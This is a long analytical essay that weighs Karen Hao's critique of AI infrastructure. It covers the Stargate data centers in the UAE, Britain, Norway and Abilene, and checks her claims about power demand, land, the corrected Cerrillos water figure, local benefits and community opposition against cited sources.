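- **Ownership and construction.** G42, an Emirati AI company, builds the data center and pays for the buildings, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.
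- **Operation.** OpenAI and Oracle run it, as the partners announced in SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*. Nvidia supplies the chips.
- **Power.** The campus is to use nuclear, solar and gas power. Stargate UAE accounts for 1 GW of a planned 5 GW. At full size the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.
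- **Use.** The computing is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, which could serve customers up to 3,200 kilometers away, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) explains.

The U.S. government also decides which chips reach the UAE. In October 2025 it approved several billion dollars' worth for American customers, including Oracle, to use there, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). None of those went to G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Soliman estimates that a gigawatt takes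 roughly 500,000 chips, so G42's allowance would fill about 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt.

The UAE therefore has jurisdiction over the site and owns the buildings, but it doesn't control the models or the supply of chips. G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, acknowledged these limits at a conference in Malaysia, saying, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). On the same panel, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that OpenAI provides the engine and the country steers. His comparison leaves out the US government, which controls whether OpenAI can supply the engine.

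Hao sees the deal as OpenAI using American diplomacy to get access to other countries' land and energy, because it is running short of both at home. Diplomacy clearly played a role, since OpenAI couldn't have equipped the site without US export licenses. The deal is also an example of the entrenchment she warned Hendrix about.

The warning about entrenchment applies better to weaker host countries than to the UAE, which owns what OpenAI is supposed to be entrenching. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX is also a partner in the American Stargate and an investor in OpenAI, so the UAE partly owns the company that is supposedly colonizing it. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE wants an economy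 that depends less on oil. In November 2025, its embassy in Washington described its American investments as part of a long-term strategy to strengthen both countries. Wang finds the same motive more generally among countries with young AI industries, which bargain with foreign companies to build up those industries.

However, the "willing partner" is the UAE's ruling family. The country has no elected body with the power to stop the project, and nearly nine in ten residents are not citizens. Schaake noted that Freedom House, which rates political freedom, gives the UAE 18 out of 100. By Hao's standard, the people have no say. OpenAI can be blamed for calling the arrangement democratic, though not for the Emirati constitution.

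Kwon defends working with such governments by arguing that engagement works better than containment. Engagement got results as a policy toward China, since the UAE gave up Chinese partners and accepted controls to keep chips from being diverted. Some China hawks in Washington still thought the deal too risky, which again suggests that people who agree on the threat can disagree on the policy. Engagement has achieved much less for democracy. The published conditions cover chips, customers and security, but not censorship or political prisoners, so nothing in them would make the UAE freer.

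War has since changed the project. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's military named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that houses US troops. In September, sources told Reuters that the UAE now expected to spread the rest of the campus across the country, perhaps with some facilities inside mountains, and to add air defenses. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. The first 200 megawatts were still due before the end of the year. People living near the site had no part in accepting the risk of an attack on it, although Iran was already targeting the base.

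OpenAI signed further agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies in the autumn, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

### Britain and Norway

OpenAI announced Stargate UK during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The project was supposed to provide "sovereign compute", which Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* explains as systems for processing sensitive data inside the country. OpenAI paused it in April 2026, saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The article also reported that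 OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before a stock market listing.

In July *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, recounted that an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was supposed to go. These reports make it harder to describe the project as a seizure of British land. But the statement about regulation does suggest a form of influence that Hao would recognize, because a government that has built its AI strategy around a company's investment has a reason to give that company the rules it wants.

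OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a 230-megawatt data center near Narvik, powered by hydroelectricity. The British company Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker expected to own it equally, with OpenAI as one of its first customers rather than an owner. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's talks ended without a contract and that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent the capacity instead. OpenAI will now use it through Microsoft, which it finds cheaper, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

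Hao expected foreign data centers to bind countries to OpenAI, but in both European cases OpenAI was the one that could leave. Abu Dhabi kept its project through a war. The difference is probably money, since Abu Dhabi's ruling family provides the buildings and also invests in the company. For countries that can't make such an offer, planning around a data center that is never built may be a greater risk than OpenAI's permanent presence.

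## Land, energy and whether the buildout is needed

Most of the capacity planned under the Stargate name is in the United States. Hao says that data centers there take land, power and water from the communities around them, and that companies build them without those communities' consent. She also told The Intercept in January 2026 that all this infrastructure is "not technically necessary". Much of her argument depends on this last claim, because the burdens are far harder to justify if the industry could do without the buildout.

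### Power

In the *Times* essay that Tony reprinted, Hao wrote that early drafts of Stargate called for a supercomputer that would need about as much power as three million homes. Those drafts were for Microsoft and OpenAI's 2024 project, which Data Center Dynamics reported might need up to 5 GW. The Irish Times' *OpenAI pitched US on unprecedented data centre buildout* (2024) equates 5 GW with almost three million homes. The ratio used in Goldman's *I met Sam Altman in Texas* (2025) would put it closer to four million. Hao's figure is therefore conservative, but it describes an earlier plan.

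Her second figure is that the world's grids will need two to six times California's power by 2030 to sustain "Silicon Valley's expansion". The source is McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, which projects that AI data centers will add 78, 125 or 205 GW between 2025 and 2030, depending on demand. California used about 287 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, an average of 33 GW, so the projected range is 2.4 to 6.2 times California's average. But McKinsey counts the whole world, including China, and the comparison assumes that every data center runs constantly at full capacity. The International Energy Agency projected in April 2025 that data centers of all kinds would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That increase is slightly less than twice California's use, just below the bottom of Hao's range.

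Hao told The Intercept that Altman aims to build 250 GW of data centers by 2033, at an estimated cost of $10 trillion, and that they would use as much power as "almost four dozen" New York Cities. At the city's average demand of 5.5 GW, the total is equivalent to 45 New Yorks. The city uses about 10 GW in summer, according to Fortune (2025), but its average is the fairer comparison because data centers run day and night.

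Altman did set out the 250-gigawatt goal in a message to employees in September 2025, calling it "audacious". According to Goldman, however, the message gave the cost only as "trillions". The $10 trillion figure looks like 250 multiplied by the cost of each gigawatt, which techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale* puts at $40 billion or more. Altman also said that costs could halve over time, which would reduce the total to $5 trillion.

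OpenAI's goal of 250 GW by the end of 2033 is not credible as a forecast. The company had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, by its finance chief's count, which is less than 1 percent of the goal. It would have to add 31 GW every year to get there. McKinsey's *Data center demands* (2025) projects that the whole world will add that much AI capacity in 2030, and that all the world's data centers together will reach 219 GW that year. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) called it infeasible to build enough gas-fired plants for Altman's plan in under a decade.

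OpenAI gives its investors a lower figure. It plans to have 30 GW by 2030 and has identified just over 8 GW of that, according to a memo described by Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Thirty gigawatts for one company is still more power than five New York Cities use. Hao said she sometimes suspects that the companies use enormous numbers to leave people too stunned to object. If she is right, people who quote 250 GW as if it were a construction plan are helping the companies do this.

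For people who live near a data center, the source of its power matters as much as the amount. Hao says most of the power will come from fossil fuels. She points to coal plants that utilities are keeping open and to the gas turbines at Musk's supercomputer in Memphis, which pollute the air of working-class neighborhoods. McKinsey expects renewables to supply 45 to 50 percent of all electricity by 2030. Even if McKinsey is right, people who live beside a data center with its own gas plant will still be exposed to the plant's pollution.

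### Land

Hao told Drilled, a climate news outlet, in October 2025 that Meta and OpenAI had both drafted plans for supercomputers the size of Manhattan. That seems much too large for OpenAI's plans. Data Center Dynamics reported that OpenAI had estimated a 5 GW data center would span about 30 million square feet. That is about 690 acres, or a twentieth of Manhattan, though a campus also needs land around its buildings. The Abilene site covers 800 acres.

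Andy Masley, a blogger and the best-known critic of environmental arguments against data centers, thinks the worry about land is altogether misplaced. In a May 2026 passage that Willison quotes, he writes that American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024 and grew more food than ever on the rest. He puts the area sold at 77 times the land that all data center properties will occupy in 2028. He adds that a data center company may pay a farmer ten times a field's agricultural value.

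That answers the fear that the country will run out of farmland. It also makes Hao's verb, "seize", hard to defend, because the farmer is a willing seller. But the neighbors didn't agree to anything, and they get the noise, the power lines and perhaps a higher electricity bill without any share of the sale price.

### The water correction

Masley also found the worst known error in *Empire of AI*. It concerns a data center that Google proposed in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, Chile, and that residents fought. The book said it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 people. Hao repeated the claim in her interview with Hendrix.

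Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, divided the book's figure for the town's annual water use, 5,097,946 liters, by the town's population. The result was about 0.2 liters per person per day, a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. He guessed that the town had measured its water in cubic meters, which are 1,000 liters each.

Hao replied in the comments under Masley's post that the number, which came from a freedom of information request, had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, her Chilean collaborator had asked the water agency whether it had confused its units. The agency never replied, and they went ahead after Chilean journalists and organizations vouched for the figure. This makes the mistake worse in one way, because she had suspected the right problem and Masley's division would have confirmed it.

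The agency eventually confirmed it. On December 17, 2025, Hao (2025) published a correction and took full responsibility. Google had listed a maximum of 169 liters per second in its filing, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. Residents of Cerrillos used about 5.10 billion liters in 2019, so the data center's maximum is 1.045 times their use, not 1,045 times. Hao now writes that the data center could use more water than the town's entire population. Masley commended her for the change.

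Hao and Masley still disagree about the 169 liters. Masley objects that the figure is the most Google would have been allowed to draw on the worst day, and that companies rarely come near such limits. A Google site in Oregon with the same limit used about a fifth of it. From that he estimates that the Chilean data center would have added 3 percent to the demand on a municipal system serving about 650,000 people. Hao replies that scientists haven't agreed on how much to discount such limits, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought 48 percent more.

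Google gave a figure between the two. After an earlier court fight, it said the site would use 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day, according to Semafor. That is about half the permitted maximum, and equals 54 percent of what the households of Cerrillos used, or 5 percent of the larger system. This is a lot of water for one building in a country in a long drought, but far from the catastrophe described in the first edition.

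The data center never used the water. Google said it would switch to air cooling, and in February 2024 a court partially reversed its permit and told the company to consider the effects of climate change. That September, eight months before Hao's book came out, Google said it would rework the plans from scratch, according to Reuters' *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one* (2024).

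Her second correction concerns AI's water use worldwide. Just after mentioning drinking water, Hao wrote in the book that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited, from the University of California, Riverside, gives that range for withdrawals, meaning all the water that data centers and their power plants take in. Most of it flows back to the source, and the study estimates that about a tenth evaporates. Masley calculates that only about 3 percent of the total is drinkable. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and explained that the figure includes water for generating electricity. Jonathan Koomey, who studies computing's energy use, told WIRED (2025) that he increasingly thinks this off-site water shouldn't count, because hardly anyone counts it for other industries.

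Hao's claim about water still holds for particular places. Masley calculated in *The AI water issue is fake*, which Willison quotes, that American data centers of all kinds consumed about 0.2 percent of the country's fresh water in 2023. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that water isn't a nationwide crisis but that AI data centers will be "a big problem" in areas already short of it. Hao cites a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of new data centers were in such areas. She overstated the shortage in May 2025 when she told Democracy Now! that these communities "do not have access to freshwater", since a place can be short of water and still have some.

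The argument about water also applies less to Stargate than to Google's older designs. The Abilene data center cools with a closed loop that needs little additional water after it is first filled. This kind of cooling generally uses more electricity, so it reduces water use but increases demand on the grid.

### What Abilene gets

Abilene, a city of about 130,000, also shows what a host community can gain. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* that local officials supported the project and that 6,400 workers were on the site by September 2025. Hotels, restaurants and landlords benefit from a workforce of that size.

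Most of those jobs end with construction. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the finished data center would have about 100 full-time employees, though the plans for the site have grown since. To attract the developers, the city also waived 85 percent of their property taxes. The remaining 15 percent can still be a lot of money when the buildings and chips are worth billions. The deal may therefore be good for Abilene, but it is a poor model for towns that hope for lasting jobs.

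In Cerrillos, by contrast, activists told Hao they expected no tax revenue because they had concluded from the documents that Google would pay taxes where its offices were registered. Her complaint that residents get nothing in return is therefore fair for some sites but wrong for others.

Electricity bills are the cost of data centers that Americans notice most. Hao told Democracy Now! in May 2026 that data centers are "hiking up people's utility prices". In PJM, the grid serving 13 eastern and midwestern states, the independent market monitor blamed data centers for most of a steep rise in the cost of reserving future power supply. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, states with faster-growing electricity demand tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the grid's fixed costs. Whether a household pays more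 depends on its region's spare capacity and on whether regulators make data centers pay for new power lines and plants.

### Whether AI needs this much computing

Hao makes two easily confused arguments that the buildout is unnecessary. One is that developers could build the same kind of AI with far less computing. The other is that society should want a different kind of AI.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the standard example for the first argument, and for Hao's point that export controls led Chinese researchers to learn to manage with fewer chips. McKinsey cites DeepSeek's report that its V3 model cut training costs about eighteenfold and running costs about 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. But V3 is still a very large general-purpose model, so it belongs with the Silicon Valley models that Hao likens to rockets rather than the specialized AI she likens to bicycles. McKinsey also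 expects developers to spend such savings on more experiments and training, so total demand for computing would hardly fall.

Hao supports the second argument with small models built for one task. Her best example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. She also cites weather forecasting and Climate Change AI, a nonprofit that lists uses such as fitting more renewable power into the grid. None of these needs a data center the size of a town, but they do need a well-defined problem and good data. AlphaFold, for example, learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Nobody has shown that a collection of such models could replace a general one that writes software, answers questions and works on mathematics.

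Hao told Drilled that before ChatGPT, AI research was heading in "the exact opposite direction", toward ever smaller models. Some of it was, but in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, OpenAI published its work on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing. In the spring of 2022, Google trained a model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both approaches had supporters, and the companies with the most money chose to scale up.

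A rough calculation gives Hao's side some support. Suppose that training a leading model takes 10²⁶ operations. In practice, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training. A hundred thousand of these chips would finish the training in about a month while drawing around 150 megawatts, or 1.5 percent of Stargate's 10-gigawatt target. If leading models need no more than this, training them cannot justify the whole buildout.

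But the final training of a model is only part of the demand for computing. Researchers also use computing to run the many experiments that lead to better methods and cheaper models. By 2030, McKinsey expects inference, the work of answering users' requests, to take up more of the capacity than training. Altman told reporters in Abilene that everything OpenAI was building wouldn't be enough to meet the demand for ChatGPT. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but The Information has also described an acute shortage of AI computing.

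Hao's claim that the buildout is "not technically necessary" therefore holds for predicting proteins but not for serving general-purpose models to more than a billion people. It is uncertain how many gigawatts that service needs, and companies that expect to raise money on their estimates have reason to guess high. Hao's stronger point is that nobody asked the public whether it wanted large general-purpose models. Koomey told WIRED that the dispute over water comes back to "what is the value of the service being delivered?", and the same is true of the disputes over power and land.

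### Consent and the local revolt

Companies often keep their plans from the people who would live beside the projects. WIRED reports that many use nondisclosure agreements to hide even basic facts. In 2022 a city in Oregon fought *The Oregonian* in court for months to avoid revealing how much water Google used there, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. An elected government was withholding the information from its own voters, so the company wasn't solely responsible for the lack of consent.

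Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. In January 2026 Hao told The Intercept that protests had blocked more than $60 billion of projects, and in May 2026 she told Democracy Now! that they had stalled over $100 billion in 2025. The first figure resembles a count by the tracking project Data Center Watch, which found $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Opponents had blocked only $18 billion of that, so "stalled" is more accurate than "blocked." Opponents won again in December 2025, when the city council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data center promoted by former senator Kyrsten Sinema, co-chair of an AI industry group.

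Hao both reports on this movement and takes part in it. In May 2026 she and a group of journalists, scholars and AI researchers launched the AI Resist List, which documents resistance to the industry around the world. She told Democracy Now! that it is meant to "center hope" and show people how to put pressure on companies. The list is useful for finding cases and methods, but not for estimating how often resistance fails.

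In her May 2025 *Times* essay, Hao warned that the world was "closer than ever" to one in which technology companies could seize land "with little consequence". That is too strong as a description of American towns in late 2026, when companies have lost projects to local opposition and OpenAI has promised to listen to communities. But Hao also called on citizens in the same essay to push back, and they did. Her theory then risks explaining any outcome, because she could cite a finished data center as evidence of empire and a canceled one as evidence that empires fall.

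A better test is whether a community's refusal lasts, as it did in Cerrillos. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for what became a Stargate data center. The developer and the landowners sued, and the township, facing an expensive case, settled the next month. The project went ahead, and the community got about $14 million for its fire departments, farmland preservation and other local needs.
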